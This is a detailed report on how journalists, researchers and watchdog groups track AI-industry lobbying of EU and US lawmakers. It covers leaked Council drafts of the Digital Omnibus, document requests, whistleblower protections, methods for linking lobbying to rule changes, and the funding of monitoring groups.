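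Leaks continued once the law reached the Council. *EU Council puts brakes on Commission's ambitions to simplify AI Act*, by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, described the first compromise text before governments discussed it on 30 January 2026. Agence Europe then saw 226 pages of governments' comments and amendments, dated 11 February.

Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* named the governments behind several positions. Only France explicitly wanted to drop the registration duty, and only Sweden fully supported the Commission's plan to let companies use sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, to detect bias in more kinds of AI system. Greece suggested December 2027 as the date for all high-risk rules, and the Czech Republic suggested August 2028. A monitor could search France's lobbying register for companies that had raised the registration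 duty.

Agence Europe summarised the 226 pages without posting them, so its readers could not check its wording against them. For example, it wrote that Denmark and Finland wanted to keep "the original timetable", which could mean the dates in the AI Act or the dates the Commission proposed.

A database kept by Austria's parliament offers a partial check. The Austrian law on EU information (JUSLINE, *§ 1 EU-InfoG*) requires the parliament's administration to keep this database of EU papers for members of parliament and the public. One entry, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Austrian Parliament, 2026), lists comments from Austria and other governments on the same compromise text. The parliament received the comments on 11 February. They are almost certainly the 226 pages, so the entry confirms that the paper exists, when it reached Vienna and what it concerns, but does not include its text.

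Whether a paper in the database is public depends mostly on whether Council officials have marked it "LIMITE", which means it is meant only for officials. The marking is not a secrecy classification. Under the Council of the EU's rules, unclassified papers without it are automatically public.

| Paper on the Digital Omnibus on AI | Marked LIMITE? | What the Austrian database gives |
|---|---|---|
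| Commission proposal, November 2025 | No | Full text |
| Agenda of the 30 January 2026 meeting | No | Full text |
| Cover note to the European Central Bank's opinion, March 2026 | No | Full text |
| Comments from 14 governments, December 2025 | Yes | Title and dates |
| Comments from governments, February 2026 | Yes | Title and dates |
| Four-column negotiating text, March 2026 | Yes | Title and dates |

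The public can therefore read when governments met but not what they proposed. In April 2026 someone asked the parliament for Austria's comments on another omnibus, on environmental law. A week later, the parliament's staff replied that they had to keep LIMITE papers secret and that the requester could ask the Council, according to FragDenStaat's *Erklärung Österreich zum Omnibus VIII* (2026), a page on a website for filing requests.

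The Council has released papers that the Austrian parliament would have to withhold. The database entry in the Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus VII* (2025) lists the December comments only by title, but the comments themselves are on the Council's website as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025), with the LIMITE mark still on the cover. The website also has the comments that 21 governments sent in late February. The Council releases such papers on request and usually after a law has passed, so the public may not have been able to read them during the negotiations.

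Officials use the mark very widely, even on a two-page note whose only question was whether to consult the Committee of the Regions, an advisory body (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

### Checking a leak and protecting its source

Reporters can often check a leaked EU paper's reference number, date and recipients against the Council's register or the Austrian database. They can also ask a second person with access, or compare two copies, as anyone could when Bertuzzi and Caroli posted copies on the same day. The official text eventually shows whether a leaked draft law was authentic. A leaked company strategy is harder to check because no official version will appear, so reporters usually ask the company to confirm or deny it.

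Posting a leaked file can expose the person who supplied it, because the file may record who opened it or the institution may have given each recipient a slightly different copy. News outlets can remove hidden data, retype the text or publish only a summary, but each step leaves readers with less to check. Many outlets also accept files through encrypted drop boxes so that they don't have to know the sender's name.

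The law protects reporters' sources better in the EU than in the US. Since August 2025 the European Media Freedom Act has generally barred governments from forcing journalists to name their sources, with exceptions that a judge or similar authority must approve. The United States has no federal law of this kind, though most states have one. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations.

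An authentic leaked paper can still mislead if the leaker has an interest in the outcome. A government that is losing an argument might release only the drafts that embarrass its opponents. Readers rarely know who leaked a paper, so they can't tell whether this happened. The best protection is to find a second draft or another government's comments, but that depends partly on luck.

### How document requests work

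A requester does not depend on a willing insider, but has to know roughly which records exist. The EU's access-to-documents regulation, adopted in 2001, sets out these steps:

1. Anyone in the EU may ask the Commission, Council or Parliament for documents without giving a reason.
2. The institution must reply within 15 working days, which it may extend by another 15 in exceptional cases.
3. It may withhold documents, or black out passages, to protect privacy, international relations, commercial interests or its own decision-making, among other things. If a document came from a company, officials will often ask the company first.
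4. If the institution refuses or misses its deadline, the requester can ask it to reconsider. This second request has the same deadlines.
5. If that fails too, the requester can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, which costs nothing but cannot force a release.

The Council handled a record 3,881 initial requests for documents in 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Jahresbericht des Rates über den Zugang zu Dokumenten (2025)* (2026), a draft of its annual report. It took 17 working days on average and extended the deadline in 37 percent of cases. Of the 11,952 documents examined, officials released 8,863 in full and refused 1,682. When requesters challenged its decisions, the Council fully upheld its refusal for 46 of 93 documents and released more material from the other 47.

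Lobbyists file document requests too. The eight people who filed the most accounted for 842 requests, more than a fifth of the total, and all eight worked for the same public affairs consultancy. A paper on one government's objections is valuable to a consultancy's clients.

Someone who saw the title in the Austrian database on 11 February and asked the Council for the 226 pages that day could have had an answer on about 6 March, if the request had taken the average time. That was a week before governments adopted their negotiating position on 13 March. With the full extension, the answer would have come on 25 March.

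The Council's figures cover all subjects. Legislative papers are easier to request than lobbying records because they are numbered and listed in a register, while a lobbyist's email may be in a single official's inbox.

### What the Commission released about OpenAI

The best-known records on AI lobbying came from the Commission. TIME obtained them through document requests and reported on them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). They cover three contacts between OpenAI and officials.

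In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record, they worried that general-purpose AI would be classed as high-risk, which would bring strict duties such as human oversight. That September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. In March 2023 it showed officials ChatGPT's safety features.

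The white paper is the most revealing of the three because it contains specific requests:

- drop an amendment that would have made systems high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work
- let companies update a system quickly for safety reasons without a new assessment
- keep some uses in hiring and education out of the high-risk category, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to review.

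No lobbying register would have revealed the requests in the paper OpenAI sent to the Commission. OpenAI also sent the paper to the Council, which is the hardest institution to monitor, so a document request to the Commission uncovered lobbying of the Council too.

Perrigo contrasted the requests with OpenAI's public calls for regulation in 2023. The contrast is real but weaker than it looks, because OpenAI wrote the white paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before its chief executive's best-known calls for regulation, in May 2023. The company told Perrigo that officials had asked for its views and that the Act had changed a great deal since then. It also said it had supported creating a separate category for powerful general-purpose models.

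If officials did ask, parts of the white paper might fall under the EU register's exemption for requested expertise, but a proposal to delete an amendment goes well beyond providing expertise.

TIME published the documents on 20 June 2023, nine months after OpenAI sent the white paper. The Parliament had adopted its position on the Act six days earlier, but the final deal was almost six months away, so negotiators and campaigners could still use the documents. "They got what they asked for", one campaigner told TIME, but establishing whether the white paper changed the law would require comparing its text with the Act's.

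### One request from filing to answer

AskTheEU, a website run by the campaign group Access Info Europe, forwards document requests to EU institutions and publishes the whole exchange. On 26 May 2025, Olivier Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory used it to ask for records of 17 meetings that advisers to Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, held with technology companies or their associations. Three of the meetings' subject lines mentioned AI and five mentioned simplification, the policy behind the Digital Omnibus.

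The summary minutes were already public, so Hoedeman asked for the rest, including emails, agendas and briefing notes. The Commission's justice department extended its deadline from 18 June to 9 July, missed it, and apologised without setting a new one. On 9 October Hoedeman asked the Commission to reconsider. The Commission extended its deadline to answer from 30 October to 20 November and missed that too.

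The department then sent 19 files, at least 178 days after the request. The Commission had already proposed the Digital Omnibus, so nobody could use the files on simplification to challenge the proposal before it came out.

The files include briefing notes for meetings with Apple and DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association. Eighteen of the 19 file names include "Redacted". Readers can't tell from the label alone how much officials withheld, because officials black out junior staff's names and phone numbers as routinely as commercial secrets.

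The Commission numbers the papers it files in sequence, and six of the 19 have higher numbers than its July apology. Either people wrote those emails months after the meetings, or officials filed them only after Hoedeman asked for them. If officials filed them late, some lobbying emails may stay outside the filing system unless someone requests them.

### A US case on AI policy

The US Freedom of Information Act gives federal agencies 20 working days to answer a request, plus ten more in unusual circumstances. If an agency misses the deadline, the requester can go straight to court. The law's nine exemptions include one for confidential business information and one that often covers internal discussions before a decision. The law does not apply to Congress or the president's closest advisers, so requesters cannot use it to get a senator's office's records of lobbying.

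In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which met in private and had not released records EPIC requested. Congress had created the commission to recommend policy on AI and defence. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its members included executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

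EPIC sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in September 2019. In December a federal judge ruled that the commission was an agency and had to answer public records requests, and in June 2020 the same judge ruled that it also had to follow the open-meeting law for advisory committees. The commission released records and began holding its full meetings in public. One released slide deck, from May 2019, presented state surveillance as an early source of demand that had helped China's AI industry grow.

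The records showed what a body with many technology executives was discussing almost two years before its final report. EPIC had to sue to get them, and few campaign groups have lawyers who can do that. In Brussels, Hoedeman could also have sued after the Commission missed its last deadline, but the General Court often takes more than a year to rule.

### Do whistleblower laws cover lobbying?

An employee who reports a dangerous AI system has better legal protection than one who reveals a lobbying campaign. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking or danger, and most lobbying is legal.

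| Insider | Main protection in 2026 | Does it cover lobbying? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI company in the EU | Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Rarely |
| EU official | Staff rules on reporting serious misconduct | Only if it involves misconduct such as corruption |
| Employee of an AI company in California | A 2025 law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, and the state's general whistleblower law | Only under the general law, if the company broke the law |
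| US federal employee | Whistleblower Protection Act | If it involves lawbreaking or abuse of authority |

The EU whistleblower directive bans employers from retaliating against people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. If an employer dismisses someone after a report, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. Employees can report inside the company or to an authority, and the Commission opened an encrypted channel for AI Act breaches in November 2025. The directive protects people who go straight to the press only in limited cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

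The directive could protect an employee who reveals that a company misled regulators about a model's risks. It probably would not protect one who reveals a secret plan to weaken the Code of Practice, because the plan would break no law. It also would not normally protect someone who shows that a company understated its lobbying costs, since the EU register's rules are not law. French law also covers threats to the public interest.

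California's AI law protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors. It does not cover lobbying. But false federal lobbying reports are illegal, so an employee who told the authorities about one could use the state's general whistleblower law. In such cases, the American system of legal duties protects insiders better than the EU's voluntary register does.

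EU officials who leak a draft law have almost no protection. Their staff rules forbid unauthorised disclosure. The rules protect officials who report misconduct to their superiors, the EU's anti-fraud office or a few other senior bodies, but not those who take it to journalists.

### Few insiders have spoken about AI lobbying

The closest thing to an insider's account in the records on AI comes from a Commission official who spoke anonymously to Perrigo about OpenAI's visit in June 2022. The official recalled that OpenAI's staff feared "overregulation" but did not say what good rules would look like. The account adds details missing from the official record, but it comes from only one side of the meeting.

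Leaks have revealed much more about lobbying by other parts of the technology industry. In 2022 Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said he was the source of more than 124,000 company files that The Guardian had received. They showed how Uber had privately courted politicians, including Emmanuel Macron when he was France's economy minister. In 2020 the French magazine Le Point published a Google plan to resist the EU's proposed platform rules, partly by increasing pressure on Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible. Google's chief executive apologised to Breton. No AI company's lobbyist appears to have disclosed anything on the scale of the Uber files.

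The lack of insider disclosures about lobbying is weak evidence that AI companies have nothing to hide. Lobbying teams are small, so an employer could quickly work out who had talked. Contracts also deter people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the news site Vox revealed it.

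### Messages that officials delete

Officials can release only the records they keep. The New York Times asked the Commission for text messages that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had exchanged with the head of Pfizer during the pandemic, and the Commission answered that it held none. In May 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission had not convincingly explained why it had none, but the court could not make it produce messages that no longer existed. Later that year the Commission admitted that a message from President Macron to von der Leyen had been set to delete itself.

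In 2016, a US federal appeals court ruled that the White House science office could not refuse to search for work emails just because its director had kept them in a private account. The same office later collected companies' ideas for the AI Action Plan. Under the ruling, emails about the plan in an official's private account can be subject to a records request, but a phone call with a company may leave no record.

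## Can monitoring show that lobbying changed AI rules?

Monitors can often find out what a company asked for and what the law finally required. Showing that the request led to the rule is much harder, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires it. Researchers have three main ways to try.

| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Set lobbyists' papers beside drafts, amendments and laws | That a rule matches a request, or that a lawmaker copied it | Whether others wanted the same rule |
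| Tracing | Put requests, meetings and drafts in date order | That a request reached the right officials before the text changed | Whether officials had other reasons |
| Statistics | Compare outcomes across many laws | Whether lobbying and success usually go together | What happened in any one case |

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues took a statistical approach in their study of American corporate donations. It covers federal rules over 14 years, enough to reveal a pattern that no single rule could. Such studies can be biased because companies choose where to lobby. Lobbying will look ineffective if they spend most on fights they are losing, and more powerful than it is if they pick fights they expect to win. AI regulation also provides few cases for this kind of study, since the EU has passed only one AI Act and one law amending it.

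### Copied amendments to the data protection law

The best-known early text comparison concerns the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which the Commission proposed in January 2012. A year later, a German website called LobbyPlag showed lobbyists' papers beside the amendments that members of the European Parliament had proposed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reported that members had copied dozens of amendments word for word. The Daily Dot reported 64 identical passages.

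Some members copied more than others. Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020) lists three British members with lobbyists' text in 22.7 to 25.5 percent of their amendments, some of it from Amazon, the American Chamber of Commerce and the trade association DigitalEurope. The share across the whole law was probably much smaller. Horten's *EU data privacy law gets a whopping 3133 amendments* (2013) gives the total number of amendments, and 64 copied passages would be about 2 percent of it. That percentage is rough because the two counts may not cover the same amendments, and LobbyPlag could only detect copying from papers it had.

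Two people rarely write the same long legal sentence independently, so identical wording is strong evidence that a lawmaker used a lobbyist's text, but weaker evidence that the lobbyist changed the lawmaker's mind. Malcolm Harbour, one of the three British members, told The Independent that he had "consulted extensively", and a member who already wanted a looser rule might borrow a lobbyist's wording to save time. But LobbyPlag's founder, Marco Maas, told the paper about a German member who had weakened the law and had "no idea" where the wording came from. That anecdote is better evidence of influence than copying alone, because someone who doesn't know where a change came from probably had no firm view on it beforehand.

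Rivals said that members who campaigned for privacy had also copied suggestions. Eva Lichtenberger, a Green member, replied that industry had sent hundreds of submissions and NGOs far fewer.

According to the digital rights network EDRi, the European Parliament's internal market committee adopted an opinion on the GDPR with wording copied from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. However, that committee only advised the committee in charge of the law, and several years of negotiation followed. The Chamber had also asked for lower fines, but the GDPR, adopted in 2016, allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, twice the share the Commission first proposed.

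In *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, Horten (2013) called it "rather simplistic" to look only at the scale of lobbying and argued that researchers must also study the politics behind each amendment. LobbyPlag, which first tracked copied text, later rated whether changes strengthened or weakened privacy. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of privacy lobbying, uses ratings of 2,179 amendments to compare political parties. A similar ranking of governments in the Council put Ireland third, but The Irish Times' *Is data privacy in the EU facing a red alert situation?* found it difficult to tell from the documents whether Ireland deserved that place. The ratings also don't show whose idea a change was.

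### Software that looks for shared views

A lobbyist can defeat a search for identical wording by rephrasing the request. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, therefore looked for texts with similar meaning. They covered the parliamentary term from 2014 to 2019 and worked in five steps:

1. They downloaded English documents from the websites of trade associations, unions and NGOs in the EU Transparency Register. A program picked out 48,970 position papers from 2,558 organisations.
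2. They collected 51,432 speeches by members of the Parliament and 104,996 amendments.
3. A language model summarised the papers and speeches. For most of the amendments, it wrote the sentence that a lobbyist who wanted the change might have put in a position paper.
4. Another model turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the texts were. Each pairing of a member with an organisation got the score of its closest match.
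5. In the version they used to draw conclusions, a further model removed pairs of texts that covered the same subject but disagreed, such as a speech for an EU–US data agreement and a paper against it.

No list of proven cases of influence exists to test such software against, so the researchers used two substitutes. These were 8,754 pairs of a member and an organisation in which one had retweeted the other, and 1,365 pairs that had met, according to published records. The researchers measured how often the software ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one, where guessing would score 50 percent. The best versions scored 76 percent on retweets and 78 percent on meetings.

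Those scores are less impressive beside the researchers' own crude baseline. Multiplying the number of amendments a member proposed by the number of position papers an organisation published, without using the text of either, scored 72 percent on meetings. Much of the software's success may simply reflect that the most active members and lobbyists meet each other.

The software also raises many false alarms. At the setting the researchers used for their conclusions, it found 32.5 percent of the retweet pairs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. The 666 members and 1,676 organisations with known Twitter accounts could form about 1.1 million pairs, so the software would flag roughly 2,800 retweet pairs and 55,000 others. Only about one flag in 20 would be a retweet pair. Some of the other pairs may well share a view without ever having retweeted each other, so the software is probably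 more accurate than that, but a single flag would still be a poor reason to accuse a politician.

Suresh and colleagues also warn that a match between an organisation and a member shows similar views, not influence. They published results only for groups, to avoid harming individual members' reputations. The results are plausible but unsurprising. Social and environmental organisations matched left-wing members more closely, and technology, farming and pharmaceutical organisations matched right-wing ones.

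The study left out individual companies, so Google's or Meta's own requests would appear only through their associations. It also missed many position papers, because its selection program found only 39 percent of those in a test sample. Newer language models can read whole documents in many languages, which would remove some of these limits. But they would still measure agreement, not whether lobbying caused it, and lobbyists can use the same models to word a request differently for each politician.

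### Matching the Digital Omnibus to companies' demands

The most detailed comparison on AI rules is one that campaigners made by hand. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) appeared in January, two months after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. The groups took eight proposed changes and quoted papers in which companies or their associations had asked for something similar. Three of the changes concerned the AI Act:

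- **Registration.** DigitalEurope wanted to "abolish the mandatory registration of AI systems". The Commission proposed to drop the duty for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring if their makers judge them not to be high-risk.
- **Delay.** DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk rules to wait until at least 12 months after technical standards came out. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. The Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates.
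- **Sensitive data.** The AI Act let makers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions. Google asked for the same permission for all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed a wider permission.

The other five changes concerned data protection, and some match what Google wanted more closely than others. Google wanted websites to be able to measure their own audiences without asking for consent, and the proposal contains that exemption. The match is looser on people's right to see their own data. Both changes would make it easier for companies to refuse requests, but Google wanted them to be able to refuse requests that took disproportionate effort, whereas the Commission proposed that they could refuse people who abused the right.

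The Good Lobby's *What if the digital omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven of the eight changes as close to the positions of big technology companies. The exception is presumably the change on automated decisions, such as refusing a loan without human review. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that lobbying by insurers seems to have been "decisive" for that change. Their evidence is that the insurers' association had taken a similar position, which shows what insurers wanted but not that their lobbying decided the outcome.

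The groups looked for industry demands that matched the package and did not list those the Commission ignored, so readers cannot work out a success rate. DigitalEurope's position paper of February 2026 partly fills this gap. The association called the data part of the package "largely an administrative clean-up" that left its main demands unmet, such as making it voluntary for companies to share data from connected products and exempting cloud software from rules that help customers switch provider. But it thought the GDPR proposal "broadly gets it right", which supports the groups' account of that part. An association that is still negotiating has a reason to play down what it has won, so its complaints are weaker evidence than its praise.

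### Which demands became law?

Only the three AI Act changes can be checked against the law of June 2026. The data protection changes are in a separate proposal, which the European Parliament was still working on when negotiators reached the AI deal in May.

| Demand | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules until 12 months after standards | Delay linked to standards, with latest dates | Delay to those latest dates, with no link to standards |
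| Abolish registration | Drop it for systems their makers judge not to be high-risk | Registration stays, with a shorter form |
| Allow sensitive data for detecting bias in all AI | Wider permission, where "necessary" | Wider permission, where "strictly necessary" |
| Pause the whole AI Act | No general pause | No general pause |

Companies got most of what they wanted on the delay, but they lost the link between the start dates and the standards, so the rules will apply on the new dates even if the standards are still missing.

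Companies won the wider permission to process sensitive data, but with the original safeguards. The text that the Council of the EU published lets makers and users of other AI systems and models process such data to correct bias only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

The demand to abolish registration failed, but companies won a concession. They no longer have to enter a summary of why they consider a system not high-risk. The public can still see that a system exists and which legal exception its maker relies on, but not the maker's reasoning. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

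Industry won on registration inside the Commission, but Parliament and the governments then mostly reversed that victory. A comparison of only the Commission's proposal with companies' papers would have missed the reversal. Generative AI companies also lost ground during the negotiations. The first leaked draft gave those already on the market an extra year to mark AI-generated content. The official proposal cut this to six months and the law to four, so their deadline was 2 December 2026.

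Comparing industry's demands with a proposal can also miss what industry gains later. The adopted law takes AI in machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The adopted law's title lists the machinery law among those it amends, but the title of the Commission's November proposal did not. The machinery change mainly helps manufacturers, many of them European, and the January analysis did not cover the change or their lobbying.

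Parliament and the Council also added two bans, one on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They prohibit companies from selling systems intended to produce such material, and they also prohibit systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards.

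The January analysis quotes no company asking for the bans, which limit what AI companies may sell. That does not show that the companies opposed them, since a company with good safeguards may even welcome a rule that catches careless competitors. A scandal is a more obvious explanation for the bans than lobbying. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reported that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had digitally undressed women and children in pictures at users' request.

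### Would the changes have happened anyway?

EU leaders, as well as companies, called for simpler rules. In October 2024 the leaders asked the EU institutions to act on two reports about Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The following month they called for a "simplification revolution", according to the Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*. EU leaders had therefore told the Commission to cut regulation a year before it proposed the Digital Omnibus.

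Those orders explain why the Commission was cutting rules, but they are less helpful in explaining which ones it cut. A general call for simplification does not mention the registration of AI systems. Companies may also have lobbied earlier, to influence the two reports or the governments that endorsed them.

In the law's preamble, Parliament and the Council attribute the delay to late standards and late national authorities. Company employees and consultants make up more than half of the committee writing those standards, so industry helped write the standards whose lateness was given as a reason for the delay. That does not show that anyone worked slowly on purpose, because many standards take years to write.

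An invented example shows how little a matching text proves when other people want the same thing. Suppose a monitor thinks, before comparing any texts, that there is a 25 percent chance that lobbying was decisive, meaning that the change would not have happened without it. Suppose also that matching text turns up in 90 percent of the cases where lobbying was decisive and in 60 percent of the others. The second figure is high because companies ask for many things, some of which officials want too. For 1,000 changes to laws, the numbers would be:

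| | Matching text | No matching text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying was decisive | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| The change would have happened anyway | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| All changes | 675 | 325 | 1,000 |

Lobbying was decisive in 225 of the 675 changes with matching text, or 33 percent. Finding a match therefore raises a monitor's estimate of the chance that lobbying was decisive from 25 percent to only 33 percent. Finding no match lowers it to 8 percent, because lobbying was decisive in only 25 of the other 325 changes. On these numbers, text comparison gives stronger evidence when it finds no match than when it finds one, provided that monitors have seen all the companies' requests.

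How much the estimate changes depends on how much more often the evidence appears when lobbying was decisive than when it was not. Suppose monitors instead find an internal email in which an official drops an objection after hearing from a company. Such an email might turn up in 30 percent of the cases where lobbying was decisive and 4 percent of the others. Finding one would raise the estimated probability that lobbying was decisive from 25 to about 71 percent, even though such emails are much rarer than matching texts.

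The eight matches in the January analysis may not be independent evidence that lobbying drove the whole package. If the Commission had already decided to loosen digital rules, that one decision could have produced all eight, and the later matches would add very little. On the same numbers, a monitor who counted each match as separate evidence would raise the estimated probability that lobbying drove the package from 25 to about 90 percent.

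### Following a request from paper to proposal

Putting documents in date order can rule out some explanations that comparing their text cannot. The best-documented sequence in the January analysis concerns people's right to see their own data. In a paper dated 16 August 2025, Google asked the German government to support limits on that right. On 23 October, Germany sent the Commission its own proposals, which the Commission has acknowledged as a contribution to the package. The Commission proposed limits on the right on 19 November.

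The order of events fits the groups' claim that Google's idea reached Brussels through Berlin, but it does not show that German officials got the idea from Google. The difference between Google's test and the Commission's is a reason to doubt the claim. A draft of the German paper from before August would help test it. If that draft already contained the limits, Google can hardly have suggested them in its August paper.

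The two groups describe a year-long campaign by technology companies for the delay, but the leaked drafts show that it entered the Commission's text only between 31 October and 18 November 2025. Companies' requests alone had apparently not been enough before then, so something may have changed in those 18 days, such as pressure from governments, news about the standards or a meeting with a company.

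### How the Commission and industry replied

The Commission "firmly rejects" the groups' allegations, a spokesperson told The Brussels Times. The spokesperson called the process comprehensive and transparent, and said civil society, small businesses and universities had "equal opportunity" to contribute. That description fits the public consultations, which anyone could answer, but not the closed workshops of September 2025, where companies far outnumbered civil society.

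DigitalEurope (2026) objected to being treated as a voice of Big Tech. Its members are 43 national associations and 120 companies, from fields such as machinery, health care and energy. Each member has one vote, and each company pays the same fee. It accused Corporate Europe Observatory of quoting its positions selectively.

The point about membership weakens the groups' case, because a match with a DigitalEurope paper shows that an association wanted the change, but not that Google or Meta was behind the request. It does not call the matches themselves into question, however. Equal votes also do not guarantee equal influence, because a large company can spare more staff to draft an association's positions.

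CCIA Europe, another technology association that the groups quoted, said it supported the recommendations of Letta and Draghi, in effect arguing that the changes had respectable sources other than lobbying. Google and Microsoft, like Meta, did not answer when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited them to respond. Large companies often ignore such invitations, so their silence does not show whether lobbying changed the rules.

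### What stronger evidence would look like

Monitors would have a much better case if they could show several of these things about the same change:

1. The company's request contained an unusual detail, such as an odd threshold or a drafting mistake, that reappeared in the law.
2. Officials had rejected the idea, or left it out of a draft, before the company contacted them.
3. No government, expert report or other group had asked for the same thing by then.
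4. Officials' own notes or emails gave the company's argument as their reason for the change.

Monitors could also avoid selecting only the requests that match a proposal. Before the next proposal comes out, they could list every public request from companies, NGOs and governments. Afterwards, people who do not know who made each request could judge which ones the proposal meets. If it met 30 of 100 company requests and 5 of 100 NGO requests, the gap would be much harder to dismiss than eight chosen examples. It still would not prove that lobbying caused the gap, because companies may have asked for more things that officials already favoured.

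The most useful records on the delay to the AI Act would be the Commission's internal notes from the 18 days between the two drafts. Monitors could formally request them, but the Commission can sometimes withhold internal opinions even after it has made a decision.

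## Who does the monitoring, and how secure is it?

Listing every public request before a proposal comes out, or suing for the Commission's internal notes, takes staff and money. Most groups that monitor AI lobbying have little of either. They depend on donors, official data and one another's tools.

### What the groups do

Some groups mainly collect official data and make it easier to use. LobbyFacts copies the EU Transparency Register and the Commission's meeting lists. Integrity Watch EU also covers the outside earnings of members of the European Parliament. In the United States, OpenSecrets gathers reports on lobbying and election money, removes duplicates and sorts the payers by industry.

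Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which run LobbyFacts, also request documents, file complaints about false register entries and campaign for stricter rules. Public Citizen does similar work in Washington and also lobbies Congress and sues federal agencies.

Few groups watch only AI companies. The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI law when OpenAI released a coding model. OpenAI denied the accusation. One writer, Molly White, produces Tech Influence Watch, which followed AI money in the 2026 midterms.

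In Brussels, a few people in groups with wider aims do much of the monitoring of AI lobbying. At the end of 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Who we are* page listed 14 staff, and only Bram Vranken's entry mentioned Big Tech. If Vranken left, the group would lose the person behind many of its document requests and findings on AI.

### Who pays for the monitors?

Four of the groups publish figures on their own funding. The figures below come from that Corporate Europe Observatory page, OpenSecrets' *2025 Annual Report*, LobbyControl's *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* and Transparency International EU's *Who supports us*.

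| Group | Money | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets | Income of $4.4 million in 2025 | Foundations 63%, individuals 19%, sales and other income 18% |
| LobbyControl | Income of €2.24 million in 2025 | Individuals 84%, two foundations 10%, other income 6% |
| Transparency International EU (runs Integrity Watch EU) | Budget of about €1 million in 2026 | Mostly foundations and public bodies |
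| Corporate Europe Observatory | Grants of €980,178 in 2023 | More than a dozen foundations; individual donors give extra |

The three European groups together have about €4.2 million a year for all their work, less than half of what Meta declares spending on EU lobbying.

LobbyControl has the most secure funding. Of its 13,225 donors in 2025, 12,654 gave less than €400 each and together provided 60 percent of its income. It accepts nothing from companies and lets no donor provide more than a tenth of its budget. It spent €119,000 more than it received that year, but its reserves of €1.21 million would cover about six months of spending. It spent only €51,629 on servers and software development, according to its *Vermögensübersicht zum 31. Dezember 2025* (2026). Salaries cost far more, so a loss of income would threaten its research before its websites.

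The Brussels groups rely on fewer donors, and some donors fund more than one group. The Adessium Foundation, a Dutch family foundation, promised Corporate Europe Observatory €420,000 for 2023 to 2026. It is also giving Transparency International EU €304,481 for 2026 and 2027 and helps fund Integrity Watch, according to Transparency International EU's *About Integrity Watch EU*. If Adessium changed its priorities, the groups behind both main databases on EU lobbying would lose money at the same time.

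The groups disagree about whose money is acceptable. Corporate Europe Observatory refuses grants from companies and EU institutions. Transparency International EU accepts money from any donor it thinks will not impair its independence. Google's charitable fund gave it £92,221 for ParliView, a project to make the European Parliament easier for the public to follow. Its Integrity Watch publishes Google's meetings with officials, so the grant creates a possible conflict of interest. Google is not a listed funder of Integrity Watch itself, and the amount of the grant is public.

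### What happens when data disappears?

Official bodies can withdraw data that the monitors need. Integrity Watch copies its data from official websites, so it lost the topic labels on meetings when the Commission stopped publishing them in 2024. LobbyFacts says its archive of old register data is the only one available, though an official portal also has some of that data.

Monitors also rely on each other's data. Public Citizen, for example, used an OpenSecrets total to calculate what share of lobbyists work on AI. Free services like OpenSecrets can disappear, as the history of American data on political money shows.

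1. The Sunlight Foundation, a Washington group that built tools for following money in politics, ran a service called TransparencyData. It began to close the service in 2015 because two other groups, OpenSecrets and FollowTheMoney, by then offered the data directly, as Sunlight Foundation's *Retiring TransparencyData* explained.
2. Those two groups later merged under the name OpenSecrets.
3. In late 2024 OpenSecrets laid off 10 people, about a third of its staff, according to Common Dreams.
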